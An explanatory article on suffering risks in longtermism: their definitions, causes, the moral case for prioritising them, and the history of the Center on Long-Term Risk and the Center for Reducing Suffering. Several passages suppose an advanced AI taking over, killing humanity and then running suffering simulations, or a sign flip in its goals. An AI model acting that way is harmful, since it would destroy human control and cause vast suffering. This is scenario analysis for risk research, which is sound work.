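# How suffering risks became a separate cause within longtermism

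## What suffering risks are and how they differ from extinction

Suffering risks, usually shortened to s-risks, are possible events that would cause vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. The idea belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason that most of the beings people can affect do not exist yet, and that their number could become astronomical if intelligent life spreads beyond Earth. A future with that many minds could contain far more happiness than the world does now, but also far more misery.

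The concept of suffering risks grew out of that of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risks are the clearest examples, because everyone would die and no later generations would live. But the definition also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved.

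Bostrom's definition of existential risk can include futures full of suffering, but many people used the term to mean extinction risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gives the example of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which at the time described its subject as "human extinction-level risks". Althaus and Gloor objected to using one term for both a future in which nobody exists and a future in which enormous numbers of beings exist and suffer. They wanted a separate term for the suffering, and credit the writer Brian Tomasik with essentially coining it in 2013.

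### The definition and its revisions

Max Daniel (2017) gave the definition that many later writers echo in his talk *S-risks*. He was speaking at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He started from a chart by Bostrom that plots events by scope, meaning how many individuals they affect, and severity, meaning how bad they are for each individual. A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Human extinction has a huge scope because it affects everyone alive and all later generations, and it removes everything valuable from their future.

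An outcome can be more severe than death. Daniel's example was the hen in a battery cage, whose life he and much of his audience thought so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence. He placed s-risks at the far corner of the chart, where that severity is combined with a scope that reaches across the universe. He defined them as risks of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering that Earth has seen, so mild suffering would not qualify even if it were spread across the universe.

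In *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, the transcript of the same talk, Daniel spoke of "severe involuntary suffering". The written version omits "involuntary", but this makes little difference. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, involuntariness is not essential to the definition. The guide focuses on involuntary suffering mainly because fewer people dispute that it is bad.

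A more important change is in what the suffering is compared with. Daniel worked at the Foundational Research Institute, which was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. The institute's definition now reads "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. Althaus and Gloor probably added this when they revised their essay, because a catalogued abstract of it, listed as Althaus and Gloor (2019), *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, still has the plainer phrase "astronomical quantities of suffering". Expected future suffering is the sum of the amounts of suffering in each possible future, weighted by the probability of that future. It includes only suffering that life from Earth may have some control over.

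The two definitions can classify the same event differently, as a hypothetical example shows. Let one unit be all the suffering on Earth so far, and suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the future contains a billion units and a 99 percent chance that it contains almost none. Expected future suffering is then about 10 million units (0.01 × 1 billion). An event that would add a thousand units is an s-risk by Daniel's definition, since a thousand times all the suffering so far is surely "vastly" more. It probably isn't one by the relative definition, since a thousand units is only one ten-thousandth of expected future suffering.

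The relative definition usefully picks out events that account for a large share of the suffering somebody might prevent. Its drawback is that the threshold depends on how much suffering one expects in the future. Two people could agree on everything about an event, including the number of victims, and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk because one of them expects more suffering overall.

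Writers outside the institute have also used the absolute standard. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025) quotes a 2022 definition by Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering. It matches Daniel's almost word for word, with "astronomical" in place of "cosmic". In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) explains that "vastly" roughly means exceeding current suffering by several orders of magnitude. He therefore does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already happened, even though by 2020 farmers were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat.

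Knutsson also mentions Gloor's broader concept of "downside risks", which covers vast amounts of anything bad, not only suffering. A galaxy of contented beings who live under permanent deception might be a downside risk for someone who values truth, but it would not be an s-risk.

How likely s-risks are depends on how they are defined, according to *S-risks*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The nonprofit thinks the future will very likely contain at least some suffering, and potentially far more than Earth has known, because there may be so many more individuals. But people often use "s-risk" to mean outcomes so bad that extinction would be better. 80,000 Hours guesses that the probability of such outcomes is very low, much lower than that of human extinction.

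### Four outcomes on a grid

Extinction concerns who survives, existential risk concerns how much of intelligent life's potential is lost, and s-risk concerns how much suffering there is, so an outcome can belong to one or several of these categories. The table sorts four hypothetical outcomes into them, assuming each one occurs.

| Outcome | Human extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Suffering on the scale of an s-risk? |
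|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies painlessly and nothing follows | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dictatorship rules the Earth and never falls | No | Yes | Not if it stays on Earth |
| A flourishing civilisation also runs vast numbers of suffering digital minds | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Misery fills the universe | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

The painless extinction is not an s-risk under any definition, provided that nothing follows it. But an AI system might kill all humans and then pursue its own projects, some of which could involve animals or digital minds. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an encyclopedia entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish on a web forum for AI safety research, describes an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. That outcome would be both extinction and an s-risk, which is why the table has "possibly" for the universe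 full of misery. In another of the entry's examples, the AI keeps humans as pets, so humanity stops developing and loses its potential, but neither dies out nor suffers immensely.

A stable dictatorship is harder to classify because the population of one planet, even in misery for a very long time, does not obviously suffer many times more than all the people and animals in Earth's history combined. A regime can pass that threshold if it settles space or learns to run minds on computers. 80,000 Hours describes a perpetual totalitarian regime, under which people suffer indefinitely, as a possible outcome worse than extinction, but adds that s-risk researchers often worry about something even worse.

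Most of the disagreement concerns the case of a flourishing civilisation that contains suffering digital minds. Daniel said in a 2017 talk that s-risks are a subclass of existential risks. The written version now includes a qualification, which its editors updated in June 2019. It gives the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who believes that the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity reaching its full potential. On that view, an s-risk has come true without an existential catastrophe.

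Althaus and Gloor make the same point with a far more lopsided case, an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones, or ten billion for each unhappy one. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk, except perhaps in the weak sense that the future would have been even better if the unhappy beings had been happy too. Knutsson confirms that writers on s-risks generally count such mixed outcomes as s-risks. Whether they are also existential catastrophes depends on one's moral view of what can make up for suffering, not on how s-risk is defined. So neither s-risks nor existential risks fall entirely within the other category.

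Another term, "hyperexistential risk", has a different threshold. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it for a "fate worse than death", meaning any outcome of advanced AI that is worse than the AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argued that an AI with a complete description of what humans value also has the information it would need to bring about what they most abhor, and that a single flipped sign in its goals could be enough to make it do so. He therefore wanted early AI designs to stay far away from any design with that property.

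A hyperexistential risk is a risk of an outcome that is worse overall than extinction, whereas an s-risk is defined only by the amount of suffering. ignoranceprior and colleagues write that arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential, giving the example of a universe tiled with severe suffering. The claim holds for that example but fails for the flourishing civilisation, which most people would prefer to extinction, unless one thinks that no amount of happiness can compensate for the digital minds' suffering. Conversely, a sufficiently cruel dictatorship on a single planet would meet Yudkowsky's test without causing enough suffering to be an s-risk.

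### How an s-risk could come about

None of these definitions depends on the cause of the suffering. Baumann sorts s-risks into three types by cause, and the Center on Long-Term Risk and 80,000 Hours have adopted these types.

Incidental s-risks arise when the efficient way for an agent to reach a goal causes suffering as a side effect, and the agent is either indifferent or unwilling to use a less efficient alternative. For example, an advanced AI might run huge numbers of detailed simulations of people to predict human behavior, and the simulated people might be able to suffer.

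In agential s-risks, somebody intends the harm. The simplest case is a sadistic ruler who controls advanced technology. Baumann also includes threats by warring parties to bring about terrible outcomes unless the other side yields. A party that carries out such a threat causes suffering on purpose, even if it takes no pleasure in it.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Animals in the wild suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and if life of this kind were common on many planets, the total suffering would be astronomical. Baumann finds this type the least worrying, partly because nobody has found any sign of life elsewhere. If humans made other planets habitable and stocked them with wildlife, he would class the resulting suffering as an incidental s-risk, not a natural one.

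The boundaries between types of s-risk are not fully settled. 80,000 Hours classes harm from indifference towards other groups as agential, while Baumann classes it as incidental. His version seems more useful because the remedies differ. A cheaper method that causes no suffering may win over someone who is merely indifferent, but it will not stop a sadist. Baumann warns against taking any of his examples too seriously as forecasts. He notes that scholars in the Middle Ages could not have anticipated the atomic bomb, and that all his scenarios together might make up only a small fraction of s-risks.

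### Why digital minds matter to the scale

Many of these scenarios involve artificial sentience, the capacity of a computer program or other artefact to have experiences and, in particular, to suffer. Artificial sentience matters because the number of sufferers could grow very quickly. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program almost at once, while an animal needs food, space and time to grow. Knutsson regards the ability to create new individuals as a basic risk factor because a fixed population limits how much severe misery there can be.

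Running digital minds faster could further multiply their suffering. Daniel opened his talk with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man wants to break the will of Greta, a copy of a human mind that lives inside a small household device. He speeds up her time so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel also feared that the first sentient programs might be unable to tell anyone that they suffer, and that their makers might create very large numbers of them without noticing the suffering.

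Whether any program could suffer is uncertain. Daniel said in 2017 that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, and he pointed to a research roadmap for whole brain emulation, the attempt to build a computer simulation that works like a particular brain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says only that digital minds might be able to suffer "according to some theories of consciousness", and calls the position philosophically controversial. Even if artificial sentience is possible in principle, that does not settle which systems have it or how anyone could tell.

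If digital sentience is impossible, the simulated people feel nothing and the flourishing civilisation in the table has no victims. Some s-risks would remain, such as the spread of wild or farmed animals across many planets. But reaching astronomical numbers of victims would be slower and take more resources, because it would require settling space with living bodies.

The institute behind Daniel's talk was committed to suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special or overriding weight to preventing suffering. But people can be concerned about s-risks without holding such a view. As the Center for Reducing Suffering points out, a future without astronomical suffering is better, other things being equal, under almost all plausible value systems.

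## The argument for making suffering risks a priority of their own

Almost everyone would prefer a future without astronomical suffering, but people can agree on that and still spend their money and careers on something else, such as preventing human extinction. Max Daniel, by contrast, called s-risks "the worst existential risks" in the title of his 2017 talk. The full case for making s-risks a separate priority has six premises:

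1. The future may be vast, and people alive today can influence it.
2. Some possible futures contain astronomical suffering.
3. The probability of those futures is not negligible.
4. Preventing them matters greatly compared with other things one could achieve.
5. People can do something about them now.
6. Few people are doing so.

A shorter version in the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide combines longtermism, a strong duty to reduce intense suffering, and the claim that the best way to reduce it is to avoid the worst outcomes. Splitting the argument into more steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. For example, someone may believe that terrible futures are possible but too unlikely to compete with extinction as a priority, or that nobody knows how to prevent them.

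### A vast future that people can influence

The size of the future gives people a reason to act only if they can predict whether their actions will make it better or worse. Someone who campaigns for kinder treatment of animals may start a movement that grows for centuries, dies out within a decade, or provokes a backlash. Philosophers call this uncertainty cluelessness, and it affects every attempt to improve the distant future.

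The Center on Long-Term Risk replies by pointing to persistent states, conditions that the world leaves only after a very long time, if ever. Suppose the world will settle into one of two such states within a few decades, and one of them is much more likely to lead to astronomical suffering. An altruist then only has to predict how an action affects those few decades, because the resulting state will persist. The center's main candidate for such a turning point is advanced AI. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to make sure its successors share it, so the goals of the first dominant AI could last.

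This reduces the forecasting problem but does not remove it, since the center concedes that it may be very hard to tell which persistent states are more prone to s-risks. Its reply also works best if something important will become permanent soon. Otherwise, the remaining option is to help later generations, for instance by spreading norms against actions that risk immense suffering. Those generations will know more about the dangers, but helping them still requires knowing what would be useful to them.

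### Why more technology could mean more suffering

A civilisation that spreads through space might also reduce suffering. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to relieve the misery of wild animals on other planets. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) considered several such hopes and found that most have a counterpart that would increase suffering at least as much. Nobody has found aliens, and any that exist may be bacteria or may not be sentient. By contrast, animals on Earth are already sentient, and some people consider it a moral duty to spread life to other planets.

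Tomasik's most general argument starts from the fact that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured more could run many orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does now. Unless suffering were extremely rare among those computations, total suffering would probably rise, even if every planet within reach were full of suffering wildlife and the civilisation were committed to helping those animals.

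Tomasik thought it about 70 percent likely that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. This is a personal estimate, and it leaves out happiness, so the 70 percent could include futures that are very good on balance.

Human extinction would not reliably prevent future suffering, since an AI that replaced humanity might still create suffering minds. Tomasik added that aliens might settle the region of space that humans left empty.

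Tomasik used illustrative numbers to compare space colonisation by humans and by aliens. He valued colonisation by aliens at −1 and colonisation guided by human values at −0.5, assuming that humans are more compassionate than the average civilisation. If human values were certain to stay in control, human colonisation would be better whenever the probability of aliens colonising space later was above 50 percent. But he also considered a 50 percent chance that a rogue AI or ruthless competition would take over on Earth, with results as bad as those of the aliens. The expected value of colonisation from Earth would then be 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75, so the probability of aliens would have to be above 75 percent. Tomasik found such confidence hard to justify, but he also called such calculations a main reason for his uncertainty about whether colonisation would be good or bad.

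Familiar kinds of suffering, such as disease, could also persist for a very long time, so someone might accept all of this and still prefer to work on them. The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on the worst outcomes because a few of them may account for most of the expected suffering. Suppose a typical future contains 1 unit of suffering, and there is a 1 percent chance of a future that contains 1,000 units. Abolishing all suffering in every typical future would remove 0.99 units in expectation. Reducing the chance of the terrible future by a tenth of a percentage point, with a typical future taking its place, would remove about as much (0.001 × 999). But if the terrible future contained only 10 units, the same reduction would achieve less than a hundredth as much as abolishing ordinary suffering. The focus on worst cases makes sense only if the worst futures are far worse than typical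 ones.

### How likely astronomical suffering is

Althaus and Gloor write that optimists usually point out that nearly all humans value happiness and want less suffering, and that technology has improved welfare in many ways. 80,000 Hours adds that there may be strong incentives to prevent s-risks. On this view, a powerful civilisation would create happiness on purpose, and most suffering would be a side effect that people wanted to avoid.

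*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019), written by the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and the Foundational Research Institute, recommends three texts to writers who want to present the optimistic side fairly: Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?*, Ben West's *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* and Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*

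The question in Shulman's title matters because energy limits how many minds a civilisation can run. Suppose a civilisation spends 99 percent of its energy on happy minds and 1 percent on processes that happen to cause suffering. If happiness and suffering of equal intensity take the same amount of energy to produce, there is 99 times as much happiness as suffering. If suffering takes only a hundredth as much energy, the two amounts are about equal.

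Althaus and Gloor agree that one should expect more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they dispute how large the margin is. Some notable effective altruists had told them privately that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor think it would take enormous amounts of evidence to justify such a ratio, given how much about the future is unknown. Even a 1 percent chance that suffering will equal happiness lowers an expected ratio of a million to one to about a hundred to one. They also point to factory farming, where technology has so far made things worse for animals.

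Proponents also argue that astronomical suffering could come about in many different ways. People tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If ten independent scenarios each have a probability of 1 percent, the probability that at least one happens is almost 10 percent (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096). This is a good reason not to dismiss the scenarios one at a time, but it does not show that the total probability is high. If each scenario has a probability of one in a million, the total is only about one in 100,000.

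Althaus and Gloor concede that happiness could also arise by accident, from processes nobody designed to produce it. But they argue that human values are complex, so fewer arrangements of matter would count as highly valuable than as terrible. An accident is therefore more likely to produce something terrible, other things being equal.

Proponents of prioritizing s-risks also suspect that optimism bias and wishful thinking make people overestimate how good the future will be. That is plausible, but people who have built careers around s-risks may be biased in the other direction, and neither bias shows how likely s-risks are.

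Vollmer and colleagues write that, for empirical reasons, most people who do research on how to reduce suffering expect a very good long-term future. They conclude that the best case for focusing on s-risks depends on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how neglected the problem is. They cite no survey, and their guidelines were meant to discourage strong pessimism, so this is not neutral evidence about what researchers think. But it is a notable concession, because they wanted more work on s-risks.

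Althaus and Gloor, who helped write the guidelines, caution in their own essay that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it. The average over all futures can therefore be very good even if the median future, the middle one when all are ranked from worst to best, is not.

### How much it matters to prevent them

If the future is good in expectation, the case for prioritising its worst versions depends heavily on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, each a chance at one of the possible futures. The tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Someone who expects 100 times as much happiness as suffering would buy the tickets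 at an exchange rate of 10, but not at 1,000.

Negative utilitarianism is a family of theories on which it takes a great deal of happiness to outweigh suffering, or no amount is enough. Absolute negative utilitarians count only suffering. Lexical negative utilitarians also count happiness, but think that no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering. Lexical threshold negative utilitarians think this only about suffering beyond a certain point. Weak negative utilitarians accept that enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, but give suffering more weight.

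The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, argues against all four. He imagines a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with only muzak and potatoes for pleasure. An absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the loss, because nobody will suffer. A lexical negative utilitarian would even cause the loss to spare one person a pinprick.

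A threshold avoids both results, because a pinprick is too mild to reach it. Ord argues against the threshold by starting with a series of pains that runs from agony down to a pinprick in barely noticeable steps. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the next milder one, the agony of a million people is only finitely many times as bad as a single pinprick. A happy year of life can surely outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness should be able to outweigh the agony too. Anyone who denies this must accept either a sudden jump somewhere, such as between two pains that hardly differ, or a limit on how much value further happiness can add.

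Knutsson (2016) replied that the threshold need not be sharp. People can tell bald men from men with a full head of hair without being able to say which single hair makes the difference. He also suggested that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If all possible happiness is worth at most 1 million units, it can make up for 500,000 units of suffering but never for 2 million. A ceiling is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that a flourishing galaxy could be hardly better than a flourishing planet, while a galaxy full of misery would still be vastly worse than one miserable planet.

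Ord objects to weak negative utilitarianism because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If one measures both by their moral importance, a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness by definition. If one measures them by their contribution to a person's wellbeing, the theory can forbid things that are good for everyone. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Someone who gives suffering more than twice the weight of happiness would have to prevent the trade.

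Knutsson replies that the problem of units is just as serious for ordinary utilitarians. He also rejects Ord's everyday examples of such trades, like going to the gym, because exercise may involve no real suffering and, if it does, it also prevents suffering later. This reply works for the gym example but not for the invented trade, where the people gain happiness and avoid no other suffering.

However, we can learn less from such trades about s-risks, because the victims of s-risks usually get nothing in return. A suffering digital mind, for example, does not benefit from the happiness of the civilisation that runs it. One can let people accept pain for their own benefit and still refuse to impose it on others.

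The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* argues that Ord makes misleading claims about negative utilitarianism and about Karl Popper, the philosopher whose remarks inspired the view.

Negative utilitarianism favours work on s-risks, and so does the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable being is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Unlike negative utilitarianism, the Asymmetry does not rank the relief of suffering above the happiness of people who already exist. Ord himself thinks it perfectly reasonable to value happiness and suffering equally and still focus on relieving suffering in the many common cases where this does more good. Whether this applies to the far future depends on what people can do to influence it.

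The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends reducing s-risks as a robust choice for people who are unsure which moral view is right, because moral views disagree mainly about what makes a future good. Others respond to the same uncertainty by putting humanity's survival first, so that wiser descendants can work out what matters and act on it.

Leaving the decision to wise descendants is risky because they may not be in charge. People who reflected carefully and controlled the future would probably avoid most s-risks. The greater danger comes from futures where an AI has taken over or settlers have spread too far apart to coordinate. Tomasik also doubted that future humans would choose well. He expected most of them to use any newly discovered source of computing power to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

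### What people can do, and how few are trying

Many things have to go right at once to create a future with great happiness and no great suffering. Althaus and Gloor liken this to hitting a bullseye, and think it could be easier to avoid whole classes of terrible outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly argues that making an AI do exactly what humans want may be extremely difficult, whereas preventing s-risks may only require solving parts of that problem.

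This comparison is plausible, but nobody can check it against results because the outcomes lie far in the future. 80,000 Hours notes that, because so much is uncertain, people in the field mostly do research or encourage others to join them. A well-meant intervention could also backfire. The center says that much current research is therefore on finding measures that would still help if today's understanding of s-risks turns out to be wrong. So the claim that people can do something now rests largely on the expectation that this research will find useful measures.

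According to 80,000 Hours, fewer than 50 people worldwide work in the field. This strengthens the case for joining it, because those who start early on a neglected problem can pick the best opportunities. But an extra person makes a difference only by doing work that others would have left undone, and people with other aims may already be doing some of what is useful. The center gives the example of political polarisation, which many people try to reduce for the sake of better government, and which may also contribute to s-risks.

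People may also neglect a problem because they have looked at it and found little they could do. Althaus and Gloor instead argue that people neglect suffering risks because thinking about vast suffering is depressing, and because preventing extinction appeals to their wish to save themselves and their families as well as to their altruism. Both explanations could be true.

### A break-even calculation

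An invented example shows how probability, moral weight and tractability interact. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a good future is worth 1. If humanity survives, there is a 99 percent chance of the good future and a 1 percent chance of a future of astronomical suffering, which is worth −w. The size of w depends on how much suffering the bad future contains and how heavily one weighs suffering against happiness.

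A donor can pay for one of two projects. An extinction project lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. An s-risk project moves a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one. Their gains are:

- Extinction project: 0.01 × (0.99 − 0.01w)
- S-risk project: 0.001 × (1 + w)

The two projects do equal good when 0.0089 = 0.0011w, which makes w about 8.1. Above that, the s-risk project does more good. If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good (w = 1), the extinction project does almost five times as much good as the s-risk project.

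For other inputs, the break-even point is 1/(r + p) − 1, where p is the probability of the bad future given survival, and r is the amount of probability the s-risk project moves, divided by the reduction in extinction risk. In the table, that reduction is always one percentage point.

| Chance of the bad future, given survival | Probability moved from bad to good (percentage points) | Break-even w |
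|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 90 |

If the s-risk project moves the same amount of probability, the chance of the bad future makes little difference to the break-even point. That chance is fifty times higher in the second row than in the third, but the break-even point only falls from 8.8 to 4.0. The amount of probability the project moves matters much more. If it moves a tenth as much as in the first row, the break-even point is 49, meaning the bad future has to be 49 times as bad as the good one is good.

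In practice, though, the two inputs are linked, because nobody can remove more probability than there is. A low probability therefore weakens the case for s-risk work. Suppose the project always removes about a tenth of the risk. If the chance of the bad future is 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent, the project lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points rather than 0.1, and the break-even point rises from 8.1 to 90.

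The example also shows why Vollmer and colleagues point to moral assumptions and neglectedness. For someone who expects a very good future, the s-risk project is the better choice if w is high or the field is so neglected that a little money would change the probabilities a lot. Estimates of w differ between moral views, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much such a project would change the probabilities.

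The calculation changes more on views where creating new happy beings has no value. Leaving aside the interests of people alive today, the good future is then worth 0 instead of 1, and the s-risk project is the better choice at any positive w.

When w is above 99 in the original example, survival has a negative expected value. The main writers on s-risks nevertheless reject attempts to cause extinction. Vollmer and colleagues warn that such attempts would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. Tomasik argued that people worried about suffering should compromise with those who want humanity to spread into space, and ask for stronger precautions against suffering in return. He thought this was much more likely to reduce suffering than a fight they would almost certainly lose.

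## How the organisations formed and changed

Tomasik set out many of these arguments on his website, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, which now has over 100 pieces. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which he advises today, credits him with much of the pioneering thinking of its early years. In a short history that accompanied a fundraising appeal, CLR says it began in 2011 as a student group in Switzerland.

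The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020, followed in July 2013. Jonas Vollmer was one of its founders. According to CLR's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all the work that year and FRI had no expenses. In 2014 it spent $28,422, which would hardly have paid for one full-time researcher. CLR says it coined the term "s-risks" in 2016, but Althaus and Gloor date Tomasik's coinage to 2013.

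In 2015 two Swiss groups, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, carried out FRI's activities. They were the predecessors of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity that built up the effective altruism community in German-speaking countries and raised money for other charities. EAF ran FRI as one of its projects, with an office in Berlin and a shared operations team.

When the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) made its plans for 2018, FRI accounted for a third of the budget. The table shows the projects that EAF had started or was running around that time, and what it decided about each.

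| Project | What it did | What EAF decided |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational Research Institute | Research and advocacy on s-risks | To make this the core of the organisation |
| Community | Supported 32 local groups of effective altruists | To transfer most of the work to other organisations from 2018 |
| Raising for Effective Giving | Raised about €3 million from the poker industry between 2014 and 2017 | To keep it going without expanding it |
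| Zurich initiative | Campaigned for a vote on giving 1 percent of the city's budget to effective development aid | To see the vote through and then stop |
| Sentience Politics | Political work on behalf of animals | To spin it off in 2017 |
| Wild-Animal Suffering Research | Looked for policies that would reduce the suffering of wild animals | To fund it only from donations earmarked for it |

### Concentrating on suffering risks

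EAF gave up these projects gradually and for different reasons. The poker project had stopped growing. The two largest online poker platforms already supported it, and extra effort no longer brought in many more donations. EAF had also tried the same model in fantasy sports, e-sports and finance, without success.

By 2017 other organisations had produced plenty of introductory material on effective altruism, so EAF shifted its local groups from recruiting newcomers to deepening the involvement of existing members. A year later it was handing the groups over to the Centre for Effective Altruism and others so that its staff could work on s-risks from advanced AI, which had become its main concern.

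The Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) also concluded that its way of raising money did not suit its new priorities. It had learned to collect donations for charities, but it now thought the best funding opportunities were individual scholars, research groups and little-known organisations. It therefore started its own fund to make grants to them.

The change made EAF's work harder to evaluate. EAF could count the money it raised from poker players and at least estimate how much of it would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but it had no comparable measure for research on s-risks. For 2018, FRI planned to experiment with a score based on the type of publication and on ratings by colleagues and outsiders. Such a score measures how good the research looks to other researchers, but not whether it prevents suffering.

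EAF also admitted in 2018 that it was a poor place to do research. Universities, AI companies and some other effective altruist organisations could offer researchers a better environment. EAF had expected some of FRI's researchers to leave for academia, and planned to support a network of people who worked elsewhere. In late 2019 it moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, hoping to attract and keep staff and to work with researchers in London and Oxford. According to CLR's history, the organisation stopped its other projects in 2019 and began to focus exclusively on research.

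On 6 March 2020 FRI announced that it would become the Center on Long-Term Risk and that the EAF brand would disappear, except in the names of legal entities (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). People had found the name "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and grandiose. The word "institute" is also legally protected in Britain, and the group was small. "Effective Altruism Foundation" no longer described the work, and after the move people could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

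The team started with over 600 ideas for a name and chose one without the word "suffering" because, in its experience, academics and other outsiders associated that word with direct charity or activism on present-day problems. CLR kept the goal of reducing suffering in its tagline and mission statement. The new name probably made it easier to approach AI researchers, but it also made CLR harder to distinguish from the many other organisations that work on long-term risks.

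### Why there are two organisations

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry and Sentientism's profile *Magnus Vinding*. Baumann had worked as a trader and researched cooperation between AI systems at University College London. Vinding had a degree in mathematics and had written several books on ethics, including *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, published in May 2020.

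The Center for Reducing Suffering says that its open-ended research on how best to reduce suffering "fills an important gap". The timing suggests that the gap opened when CLR narrowed its focus. In 2017 FRI still did both advocacy and research, but by 2020 CLR had turned away from public moral advocacy, and its main priority was conflict between AI systems. It was no longer an obvious place to work for someone who wanted to make the moral case for prioritising suffering, or to study s-risks without starting from AI.

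CRS took up the work of developing ethical views that give priority to suffering and studying, in general terms, how to avoid the worst futures. CLR looks for changes that AI companies and researchers could make.

The split does not seem to have been hostile. Baumann was on CLR's board by 2021 and is still a trustee. In 2021 he also replaced Tomasik as one of the managers of CLR's grant fund. Tomasik now advises both organisations.

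CLR and CRS differ more in how they approach the public. In its appeal for 2023, CLR said that making s-risks more prominent could be harmful and that this limited its outreach. CRS gives away its books at conferences. In 2024 it handed out 250 copies of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* at an event in London and more than 100 books at another in the Nordic countries, and it distributed thousands in all, including digital copies (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2024).

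### Independence and a change of structure

CLR worked in London for two years before it became a British charity. It registered on 7 July 2021, according to the *Governing document* entry of the Charity Commission for England and Wales. CLR moved its operations out of the Swiss foundation at the end of that year, although finalising the transfer was still on its list of tasks for 2022. The charity's official purposes concern education about emerging technologies and do not mention suffering, in keeping with the choice of name.

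CLR's leadership also changed. Stefan Torges became co-executive director alongside Vollmer in 2018, and Jesse Clifton, the main author of CLR's research agenda, had joined as research director by early 2020. In 2021 CLR gave wide authority to its lead researchers, Clifton, Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo, who set priorities for themselves and their teams. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* explains that this was meant to help the organisation grow. CLR then had about 14 full-time-equivalent staff, up from about 10 in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* (2020).

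The growth did not last. Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in 2022, and staff later took voluntary pay cuts because of a funding shortfall. Three staff members left in 2023. Torges, who had shared the leadership as director of operations, had also left by the end of that year. CLR made Clifton its sole executive director, as Clifton (2023) reported. He considered moving some staff to the San Francisco Bay Area, where far more AI research takes place.

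### A director's doubts

Clifton resigned as director in January 2025 because he no longer thought he could expect to reduce s-risks as he had hoped. He had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether efforts to reduce s-risks will decrease or increase total suffering in expectation (Clifton 2025, *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*). This doubt is more serious than thinking the work has little effect, because the work might increase suffering, and higher stakes make that possible harm larger.

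CLR had been thinking about the problem for several years. In its review of 2021, it wrote that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or not yet robust enough to carry out. Long discussions about unintended harm had led some staff to study methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty.

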